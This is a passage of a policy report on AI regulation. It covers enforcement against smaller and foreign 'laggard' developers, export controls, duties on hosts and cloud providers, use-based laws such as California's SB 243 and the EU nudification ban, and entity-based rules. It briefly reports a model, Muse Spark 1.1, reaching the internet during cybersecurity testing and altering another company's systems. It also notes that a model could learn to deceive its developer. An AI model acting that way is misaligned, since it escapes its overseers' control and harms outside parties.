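A domestic startup is the easiest to reach. It has a registered address where the Attorney General can serve papers, and usually investors who will ask about a lawsuit. SB 53 sets no fine for a company this small, but the legislature could add one. A large fine is a limited threat, though, because a startup with $300,000 in the bank can't pay $1 million and may close instead. A court order to stop selling its product would probably worry its founders more.

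A foreign company that publishes open weights has little reason to fear a Californian fine unless it owns something in the United States, since courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. But it may still lose American income. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement before using the model commercially. If the government barred American hosts from signing such agreements, Moonshot would lose money, although copies of the weights would stay in circulation.

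The EU has more direct powers. Its AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, and the regulator can order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to appoint a representative, so officials would have none to contact for many laggards.

Academic and volunteer projects vary in how easily a disclosure rule can reach them. The Allen Institute for AI has an office and staff, so officials could reach it as easily as they could reach a startup. A volunteer project may have contributors in a dozen countries, no bank account and no power over people who have already copied its work. Officials could pursue the nearest contributor, but that person would probably just stop contributing. University projects depend on grants and computing time, so their funders could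 require test results without a lawsuit.

An anonymous uploader can ignore a penalty. Investigators could ask the hosting site for account details, but this is slow for one model among tens of thousands, and the details may be only a false name and a disposable email address. Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model only with approved researchers, but in March 2023 someone leaked them through a file-sharing network with no central host. Meta asked websites to remove copies but never regained control of the model.

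| Developer | Whom officials could penalise | What they could withhold | What they still control after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic startup | The company | Permission to sell, government contracts | The startup's own service |
| Foreign company with open weights | A local branch or representative, if any | Hosting, licence income, advanced chips | Sales and future models |
| Academic or volunteer project | The institution, or individual contributors | Grants, computing time, hosting | The official page and later versions |
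| Anonymous uploader | Usually nobody | The account and the page | Almost nothing |

### The White House framework of August 2026

The federal government has so far made little attempt to reach laggards. On 4 August 2026 the White House presented leading AI companies with a framework for testing models before release. It follows a June executive order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

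The framework is voluntary and covers only closed American models whose benchmark results show state-of-the-art hacking ability. American open-weight models are exempt. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will probably have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not. A closed developer can therefore also escape review if its models are less capable. This may apply to SpaceX, which owns xAI, one of the clearest examples of a lax developer.

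*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that open models did not yet match the best closed American ones, which may explain the exemption. It describes the administration's general aim as limiting security risks without regulating so heavily that the country loses the technology race with China. Competition at home may also have mattered. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accusing the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

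Chinese open-weight models are outside the framework because it depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and "China doesn't care about that", as a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, thinks the exemption could help Chinese developers.

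In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) makes the most detailed case against the exemption for open-weight models. He argues that a company's decision to publish a model's weights has no bearing on whether it should test the model. During cybersecurity testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to let Meta skip the tests on the new version that a closed model would need.

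Testing an open model is useful even if users can remove its safeguards within minutes, which is a common objection to testing those safeguards. A test can also measure what the model is able to do, and defenders need to know that whether or not the safeguards last. If the government is going to act on the results, it has to do so before release. MacCarthy answers the objection differently, arguing that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. This isn't very convincing, because the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and close the account.

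The capability gap is still a fair argument for exempting American open models. In December, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind the frontier, so exempting it probably concealed no new danger. The more capable open models were Chinese, and a voluntary scheme would not have covered them even without the exemption. If an American open model suddenly became much more capable, the government might still review it, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

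The framework's text was still secret more than two months after the meeting. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, found it still unpublished and could not tell which models it covered. Neither reported a change to the exemption. Without the text, a developer near the boundary can't check whether the framework applies to it, which is a serious defect even in a voluntary rule.

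The leading labs may have little choice about the review, which Conner calls "de facto" licensing. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later.

### Export controls before and after publication

The leading labs had already seen the government apply export controls to one of them. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

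The directive was crude, but Anthropic could obey it because the models ran on servers it controlled. Moonshot could not have obeyed a similar directive for Kimi K3 after publishing the weights.

A developer could in principle check who its customers are before letting them download a model. But according to an earlier article in Just Security, such checks would end open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule avoided the problem by covering only certain closed models' weights. The Trump administration never enforced that rule and formally removed the category for model weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

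The same November rule tightened control over computing power, which a developer needs before there are any weights to publish. Chinese companies have trained models on advanced American chips in overseas data centres. A supplier now needs a licence to provide such chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to

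12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They could train Kimi K2, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, in a little under four months, but they would need more than ten years to reach the American disclosure threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The chip rule can therefore affect a foreign laggard whose training runs are far too small to fall under the state disclosure laws.

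The crackdown on distillation may already be slowing Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with both companies' plans, who say Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation, and that the chip rule could delay the model until 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week.

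Chip export controls provide no information about whether a model is safe, and they also hold up harmless research. The Commerce Department could perhaps make them more useful by attaching conditions to licences, such as requiring a developer to let American testers examine a model before publishing its weights. A Chinese company might agree if it badly needed the chips, but it would have no reason to if it already had enough.

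### Putting the duty on intermediaries

Most people get a model from a website, a cloud provider or an app, and American companies run many of these. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often better placed than export officials to deal with misuse.

MacCarthy would use intermediaries to enforce a ban on models that fail a safety assessment. People need somewhere to download the weights, such as Hugging Face, or somewhere to run them, such as servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. But he also quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American users.

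MacCarthy's argument works better for large models than for small ones. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, so the model needs at least 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece to run. Most users would have to rent those chips, whereas a small model runs on a laptop without a cloud provider.

A determined user could rent servers abroad to run even a large model. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their chips the day it came out. The technology site Notebookcheck tells its readers that if American intermediaries drop a model, "your route changes, not the model". MacCarthy accepts that foreign servers are the real limit on enforcement and hopes China will cooperate on a few shared dangers.

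A ban would also be expensive for American companies that use these models lawfully. Notebookcheck lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5, about 36 times as much. The models aren't equally good, but a company that needs only a simple one would pay much more for every task.

#### Cloud providers

A disclosure duty on cloud providers would be less drastic. Just Security found only one case of a major provider publicly claiming to have specifically tested a Chinese model, when Microsoft launched DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the testing to customers. If 500 businesses use the same model through one provider, it would be much cheaper for the provider to test the model once and publish the results than for each business to test it. Copying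 does little to undermine this duty, because the provider knows which models it sells.

In 2025 the Trump administration discussed a harsher measure, an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, as Axios reported. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked it, but by September 2026 the administration was reportedly considering it again. Since nobody can guarantee that a language model is secure, cautious providers would probably stop offering Chinese models, and the order would work much like a ban.

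The Commerce Department can also restrict foreign technology that threatens national security. It used this power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 and against Chinese connected cars in 2025. Just Security suggests using it to stop American companies from hosting particular Chinese models, with the government first publishing test results to justify the decision.

#### Model-hosting sites

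California has already passed a law on labelling AI-generated content that applies to hosting sites. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers model weights for download may not knowingly provide a generative system that lacks the required disclosures, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The main disclosure is a hidden mark in images, video and audio that identifies the system that made them. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation.

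The labelling law originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026, removed that minimum, so the law now covers anyone who produces a generative system publicly accessible in California, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. The law requires disclosure about where content came from rather than about dangerous capabilities. Together, the two laws appear to make hosting sites responsible for some of the laggards that the state can't find.

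The arrangement has weaknesses. A user who downloads an image model can delete the step that adds the mark. A site that never checks its models can escape liability because the rule covers only sites that "knowingly" break it. Operators worried about liability might block every model whose developer hasn't filled in a form. A model that one site removes can reappear on another within hours.

A duty to run a simple safety test and publish the result might work better. At the token price assumed earlier, the 1,200-prompt test would cost under $2 a model. Testing all 80,000 modified Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024 would have cost about $144,000, plus a good deal more for grading the answers and loading so many models. A site could start with the most downloaded models. Public scores would also help criminals find models that refuse nothing, but many uploaders already advertise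 such models as "uncensored".

#### App stores and business customers

App stores can remove a developer's chatbot, but they can't stop people from downloading its model weights elsewhere. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores that week, and the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights. Enforcing a rule through app stores can therefore help protect consumers, but it does little to limit what attackers can do.

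Business customers are harder for developers to avoid, because a bank or hospital can ask for test results wherever the developer is based. Governments can do the same when they buy models. According to Sharma, every restriction on Chinese models that Congress has enacted applies to the government's own purchasing, partly because an outright download ban may not be lawful. One law ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

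Just Security describes how a voluntary standard can spread through contracts. A federal guideline on protecting sensitive information began as advice and is now a condition of defence contracts. A standard for testing models could become a contract requirement in the same way. It would do little about a criminal with a copy of the weights, because they have no customers who could require them to meet it.

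### How open-source developers changed California's bills

Any duty on laggards has to fit the way open projects work, and recent California bills often don't. The state's 2025 Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at set-up and pass an age range on to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but many versions of Linux, a free operating system maintained partly by volunteers, have no central user accounts. The law also seemed to make people who had contributed a piece of code responsible for compliance.

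Slater reports that after open-source organisations, developers and users objected, legislators revised the law through another bill, AB 1856, so that it would cover finished consumer products rather than their components. The revised bill also exempts distributors whose licence lets people copy, redistribute and modify the software. Colorado took a similar approach. But EFF's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) complained that the May version of AB 1856 would also have required browsers and websites to ask users' ages.

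The dispute over SB 1000 was more relevant to laggard AI developers. The bill required a developer to revoke a customer's licence if the customer altered the system so that it no longer complied. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, pointed out that open-source licences are permanent by design. They proposed the EU's approach, under which a developer can instead tell downstream users about good practice in its documentation. Not all open-source advocates agreed. The Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) circulated a template letter disputing that the bill conflicted with open-source licences.

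Amendments in June limited the duty to customers the developer could identify, and stated that developers did not have to monitor their customers. A developer who posts a model for anyone to download would rarely have an identifiable customer. The changes made the bill more workable, because the original developer often cannot control what happens to a model after release.

An exemption can also fail to help. California's AB 2047 would require 3D printers to block the manufacture of guns, and *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* calls the bill's protections for open source ineffective. Slater adds that developers need legal and technical expertise to win such protections. Unlike GitHub, a volunteer with a fine-tuned model can't supply that expertise.

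Slater's general rule is that duties should match what a developer knows and controls. This works well for fine-tuning. A volunteer who fine-tunes a model can describe their own changes but can't know what a stranger will do with the result. If a law held volunteers responsible for that use, its main effect would be to make careful people stop publishing.

### Choosing whom to regulate

Startups are the only laggards a state can regulate directly at low cost. A light duty, such as publishing a standard test result, would cost little to enforce and would force few startups to close or move. Volunteers and anonymous uploaders are better left to the hosting sites, which can ask them to describe their changes or run a test themselves. Suing individuals would take up an Attorney General's time and discourage the people most likely to cooperate.

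An American state can do little about the developers that matter most for catastrophic risk, which are well-funded followers such as Moonshot and Z.ai. The federal government and the EU have more influence, but only while a developer still needs chips or wants customers. Requiring large cloud providers to publish test results for every model they sell would use some of that influence and impose only a modest burden. The weights would remain legal to download, and a developer hoping for American business would have a reason to help with the tests.

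Frontier labs are still the easiest source of detailed information about a new danger. They have offices and revenue that the law can reach, and they usually hold the weights on their own servers when they first discover what a model can do. A hosting site receives a model only once its developer is ready to publish it, and knows little about how it was trained. Ease of enforcement is therefore a reason to keep the fullest duties on frontier labs and give cloud providers and large hosts a narrow duty to test. It is also a reason not to aim a rule at laggards as a class, because the rule would fall mainly on American startups while the foreign developers that prompted it carried on as before.

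## Rules triggered by how AI is used

A use-based rule names an activity, such as running a companion chatbot, or a harm, such as making fake nude pictures, and applies to everyone who provides AI for it. Google and a two-person startup have the same duties under such a rule. Compute and revenue thresholds, by contrast, depend on the size of a developer's model or business. Use-based rules can reach careless small developers that no workable compute threshold would cover. But they are poor at catching dangers that appear inside a lab, and a rule covering a very broad use also burdens many harmless companies.

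### Companion chatbots in California

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). The law regulates AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer-service bots, simple voice assistants and video-game characters that can talk only about the game.

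The duties fall on the "operator", meaning anyone who makes such a chatbot platform available to a user in California. The law has no threshold for revenue, users or compute, and no exemption for small firms. An operator need not have trained a model, so the law covers a startup that writes a personality for another company's model and puts it in an app.

Most of the disclosure goes to users. An operator must tell them that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and warn them that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. It must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis line, and must publish the details on its website.

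These duties began on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many crisis referrals they made. The office will publish data from the reports. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, since a high count could mean that an app attracts many distressed users or that it is good at recognising them.

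Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and at least $1,000 per violation. This matters for small companies because an injured user can sue even if no regulator or journalist has heard of the app. According to a California State Assembly committee paper, an earlier version of the bill would also have required regular outside audits with a public summary, but the enacted law does not require them.

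Several protections for minors apply only if the operator *knows* that a user is a minor, so a company that never asks about age has fewer duties. It is also unclear how far the law extends beyond startups. An analysis for the California Legislature distinguishes services marketed as companions, such as Replika and Character.AI, from general models such as ChatGPT. But the law's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and many people use ChatGPT for company.

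### The EU ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic fakes of them undressed. Some give away the first few images in exchange for an email address (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

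A company that puts a system on the market breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- making such material is the system's intended purpose;
- such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

Someone who merely uses a system breaks the ban only by using it to make the forbidden material.

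The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps doesn't require providers to publish anything. The European Commission instead gets information from larger companies under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced that on the first day it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps off their services. That is a sensible way to find out about hundreds of obscure providers, which would be unlikely to answer a questionnaire.

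Small firms are not exempt, but their maximum fines are lower. A large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is *lower* (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A startup with sales of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. Read literally, the rule sets the maximum fine for a startup with no sales at zero, although authorities could still order its product off the market.

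National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and victims can also go to court. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi accepts that the bans are meant to address real harms but objects that legislators rushed them and bypassed the Act's procedure for adding prohibitions. Britain uses criminal law instead. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) contains police guidance on the new offences of making or supplying these image generators.

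### Consequential decisions in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad law on "high-risk" AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original law was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

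Colorado's new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure* lists the areas covered as employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, education and essential government services. The company making the decision must tell the person beforehand that it uses such technology. If the result is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*.

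A rejected applicant can correct inaccurate data and sometimes get a human review. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the law exempts many of the industries and entities most likely to use these tools, and that only the Attorney General can enforce it.

A person who has just been refused a loan will probably read the explanation closely, but one applicant can't see whether a tool refuses twice as many women as men. Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to assess the effects of their systems, and its replacement drops that requirement. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the replacement also drops the duty to prevent discrimination by algorithms.

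Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

### Deepfake models made at home

Fake images of real people are probably the clearest case in which the smallest developers do much of the harm. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied Civitai, a site where people share image models, and collected every model tagged "Celebrity". The tag almost always marks a variant trained to produce realistic pictures of one named person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 models with this tag, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Not all of the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

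The researchers then labelled 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,081 were intended to depict identifiable people. Among such models, 96% targeted women.

Most of the "Celebrity" models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes little computing power because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on for it. Many uploaders needed only about 20 photographs. According to one online tutorial, an add-on can be finished in 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming card has.

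Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they counted models that can depict a real person, not sexual images. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude". The tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags.

No compute threshold could have caught these models. A top gaming card performs at most about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second, so 15 minutes of training takes no more than

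900 × (3.3 × 10^14) ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP.

The American threshold is more than 300 million times higher, and the EU's is more than 300,000 times higher. Adding the compute used for the original model would still leave the total below the American threshold, since Stable Diffusion took far less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

A disclosure duty on the uploaders wouldn't have achieved much either, because they were unlikely to file reports. There were 2,804 of them, many presumably hiding behind usernames, and together they received tips worth only about $1,500. But 1,407 of them uploaded 96% of the models, including one person who uploaded 975. The other 1,397 uploaded just one each. A hosting site could have removed nearly all of the supply by acting only against repeat uploaders.

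It is uncertain whether the EU ban now reaches such variants, because it covers AI systems, and a LoRA add-on is only a component that someone else combines with a model. Who is responsible depends partly on what counts as a "significant technical modification". If adding a downloaded file to Stable Diffusion doesn't count, the companies that make the original image models may have to guard against what the add-ons do. If it does, those companies are largely safe, and the authorities have to find the uploaders. The final guidelines may settle this.

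In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) call for the ban to explicitly cover the misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and found 46 women and four men depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. The link was often indirect, and only eight, all women, appeared in fake images that were still online. They argue that the EU's strongest existing duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites. Critics make the same complaint about frontier AI laws, and in the case of websites there is good evidence for it.

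Larger intermediaries still have much work to do. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and that only 3% had any moderation. The harm also extends beyond hobbyists. In early 2026, regulators in several countries investigated X after xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of real people. The EU ban applies to xAI too.

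### Companion-chatbot startups

The best-known case against an AI companion company concerns Character.AI, then a startup. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. She alleged failings in how the product presented itself to a child and how it responded when he mentioned suicide.

A compute threshold would normally miss such a company. If the company rents another developer's model and writes only the instructions, its own training compute is zero, so no threshold above zero would cover it. If it fine-tunes an open-weight model, it could cross the American threshold only if SB 53 is read as also counting the compute used to train the original model, and only if that model was very large.

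SB 243 does reach laggard developers, and it addresses roughly the right failings. It requires a startup that has never thought about suicidal users to write a protocol before it lets anyone talk to its chatbot. Like SB 53, though, it sets no test the protocol must pass. A company could publish a sensible protocol and still run a chatbot that misses most signs of distress. The private right to sue gives the duty some force, but nobody yet knows how courts will apply it.

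The harm is also not limited to small developers. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over the suicide of their son, who had had long conversations with ChatGPT. A law would have had to apply to both startups and frontier labs to cover Character.AI and OpenAI.

### The case against use-based rules

Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, think use-based rules are the wrong way to regulate frontier AI. Their main example in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) is Texas's HB 1709, a bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. They report that at least a dozen states had seen proposals with the same basic framework.

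HB 1709 would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking, insurance or healthcare. A "decision" included the small choices that lead up to a final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that advertises a job on social media. The site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, so the company might have to assess the algorithm. It might also have to assess a chatbot if an employee used one to help write the job description.

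Their example is a small business, but by their own account the bill exempted corporate users that qualified as small businesses. The point still holds for a hospital or a large retailer. They add that such companies would have to answer technical questions that even AI researchers sometimes can't answer, and that senior managers would respond by taking control of every use of AI. New technologies tend to bring benefits when people throughout an economy can experiment with them, so the lost benefits could be large even if each assessment were cheap.

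Later events give Ball and Ramakrishnan some support. Colorado repealed its broad law before it took effect, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. SB 243, which covers one product, and the nudification ban, which covers one harm, both took effect. The problem seems to be breadth rather than regulating use as such. A companion chatbot company can tell fairly easily that SB 243 applies to it, and a hospital drafting a job advertisement can tell that it doesn't. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some use-based rules may be justified, so they might not object to SB 243 or the nudification ban.

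Their other argument, that some dangers arise before anyone uses a model or without any user being at fault, is harder to answer by drafting a better law. A model may learn during training to deceive its developer. A spy may steal the design of a better training method, or an employee may sabotage a lab's safety systems. Even when harm reaches users, they usually can't detect the fault in the model, and a rule about users makes little sense if the danger is that the model will defraud them. The July break-in at Hugging Face fits this argument well, since it began in a test, with no customer or product for a use-based rule to regulate.

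### Their objections to model-based rules

Ball and Ramakrishnan are almost as critical of rules triggered by a model's properties. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that improved through reinforcement learning and by spending longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's compute threshold. Hundreds of small models working together might also be more dangerous than one large model, even if none of them exceeded the threshold alone.

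States could also reasonably differ on how to count compute. They would have to decide whether to include work lost when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier copy, and whether the computation one model uses to generate training data for another counts toward the second model. If a model keeps learning after release, its training never ends. Companies would prefer the counting rules that kept them below the threshold.

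A legislator could respond by triggering the duties whenever a model shows a dangerous property. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be worse, because a lab would take on legal duties by finding such a property, so the legally safest course would be not to look. The public depends heavily on labs' own research to learn about new dangers, so this trigger could suppress the information that a disclosure rule is meant to produce.

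Some of Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism applies less to SB 53, which Newsom signed 12 weeks after their paper appeared. The law counts reinforcement learning toward the compute total, and once one model crosses the threshold, a large developer's duties extend to company practices such as protecting unreleased models. Their paper had described this kind of mixture as a possible "sensible, intermediate step".

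### Regulating the company

Their own proposal is an entity-based rule. For example, it could cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies were developing frontier systems in 2025. A covered company might have to report regularly whether it had found new dangerous abilities in *any* of its systems, and report major decisions as it made them. Nobody would have to decide whether a heavily modified model counted as a new one.

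A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

Unlike California's revenue test, a spending test would cover a lab that had raised several billion dollars but sold nothing. It would very probably cover xAI as well, so a rich but lax developer would not be exempt.

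The entity-based rule would not cover a lax startup that spends $20 million a year, and Ball and Ramakrishnan intend this. They want to spare small companies the cost and keep the few officials who understand AI focused on the frontier. They also acknowledge that models well behind the frontier could eventually help people build biological weapons. If only a few companies made such models, a second entity-based rule might cover them. Otherwise, they admit, they "do not have any very good answer". Restricting who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They place more hope in strengthening society's defences, partly with the help of frontier models.

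### Three triggers and four cases

The table applies the three triggers to the kinds of danger each side worries about. It uses California's compute threshold and the $1 billion example of an entity-based rule.

| Case | Compute threshold | Entity-based rule | Use-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal misuses a frontier model | Covers the developer | Covers the developer | Covers the criminal, and the developer only if the law lists this misuse |
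| A lab uses a dangerous model only in-house | Covers the lab if the model is large enough | Covers the lab, whatever the model's size | Usually misses it |
| A hobbyist publishes a harmful fine-tune | Misses it | Misses it | Covers it if the law lists the harm |
| A startup runs a careless companion chatbot | Misses it | Misses it | Covers it |
| Harmless developers covered as well | A few rich companies | At most a few rich companies | Very few under a narrow rule, thousands under a broad one |

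Compute-based and entity-based triggers have nearly the same effect when the concern is criminal misuse of a frontier model. Both require the lab to explain its safeguards before a crime occurs, and neither covers many harmless developers, because few companies can afford to reach either threshold. A use-based rule against AI-assisted hacking would add little, since hacking is already a crime.

The triggers differ more clearly for the model used in-house. A spending trigger applies to it regardless of the lab's revenue or the model's training compute. A use-based rule could cover it only if legislators listed AI research itself as a regulated use, which would also cover every university department that trains a model.

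The number of harmless developers a rule covers matters most when the harm comes from fine-tuning. In Hawkins and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, a duty on everyone who published a variant of Stable Diffusion or Flux would have covered 15,349 models to reach the 2,081 that depicted real people, or more than six others for each one. A compute threshold low enough to reach the same models would cover almost anyone who trains a model on a gaming computer. A ban on the harm itself should affect very few innocent people, although the authorities would then have to prove what each variant is for.

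SB 243 covers all companion chatbot companies, both careful and careless. That seems acceptable, because a notice, a protocol and a yearly count cost far less than a safety framework. A law like HB 1709 would also have covered a careless startup, if it was too big to count as a small business, but it would have covered a large share of Texas employers too. Another reason to draft such duties carefully is that a weak rule for downstream companies can sometimes reduce overall safety.

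A well-funded follower that publishes the weights of a very capable model is an important kind of laggard, and it could still escape all three triggers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, was below the American compute threshold. A use-based rule would apply to a criminal who used such a model rather than to its developer, and the entity-based rule would cover Moonshot only if it spent $1 billion a year.

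A foreseeability test like the one in the nudification ban could cover this case. A law could apply to any provider, whatever its size, if its model lacked reasonable safeguards and help with a biological weapon was a foreseeable and reproducible result of the model. But someone would have to test the model first. And because users can easily strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, a strict reading of the test would amount to a ban on publishing the most capable open-weight models.

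## How a duty on one company changes the safety effort of another

When a startup builds a chatbot on a lab's model, both companies affect how safe the chatbot is. If a law sets a safety standard only for the startup, the lab may do less, because the startup now has to make up the difference. Under some conditions, the product ends up less safe than it would be without the law. This is an argument against moving duties from frontier labs to the small companies that build on their models, but not against giving duties to both.

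### Two firms and a safety floor

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, describes the problem with a small economic model. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer gives the example of restaurants and their suppliers. If restaurants had to inspect every ingredient and large suppliers had no duties, the suppliers might relax their own checks.

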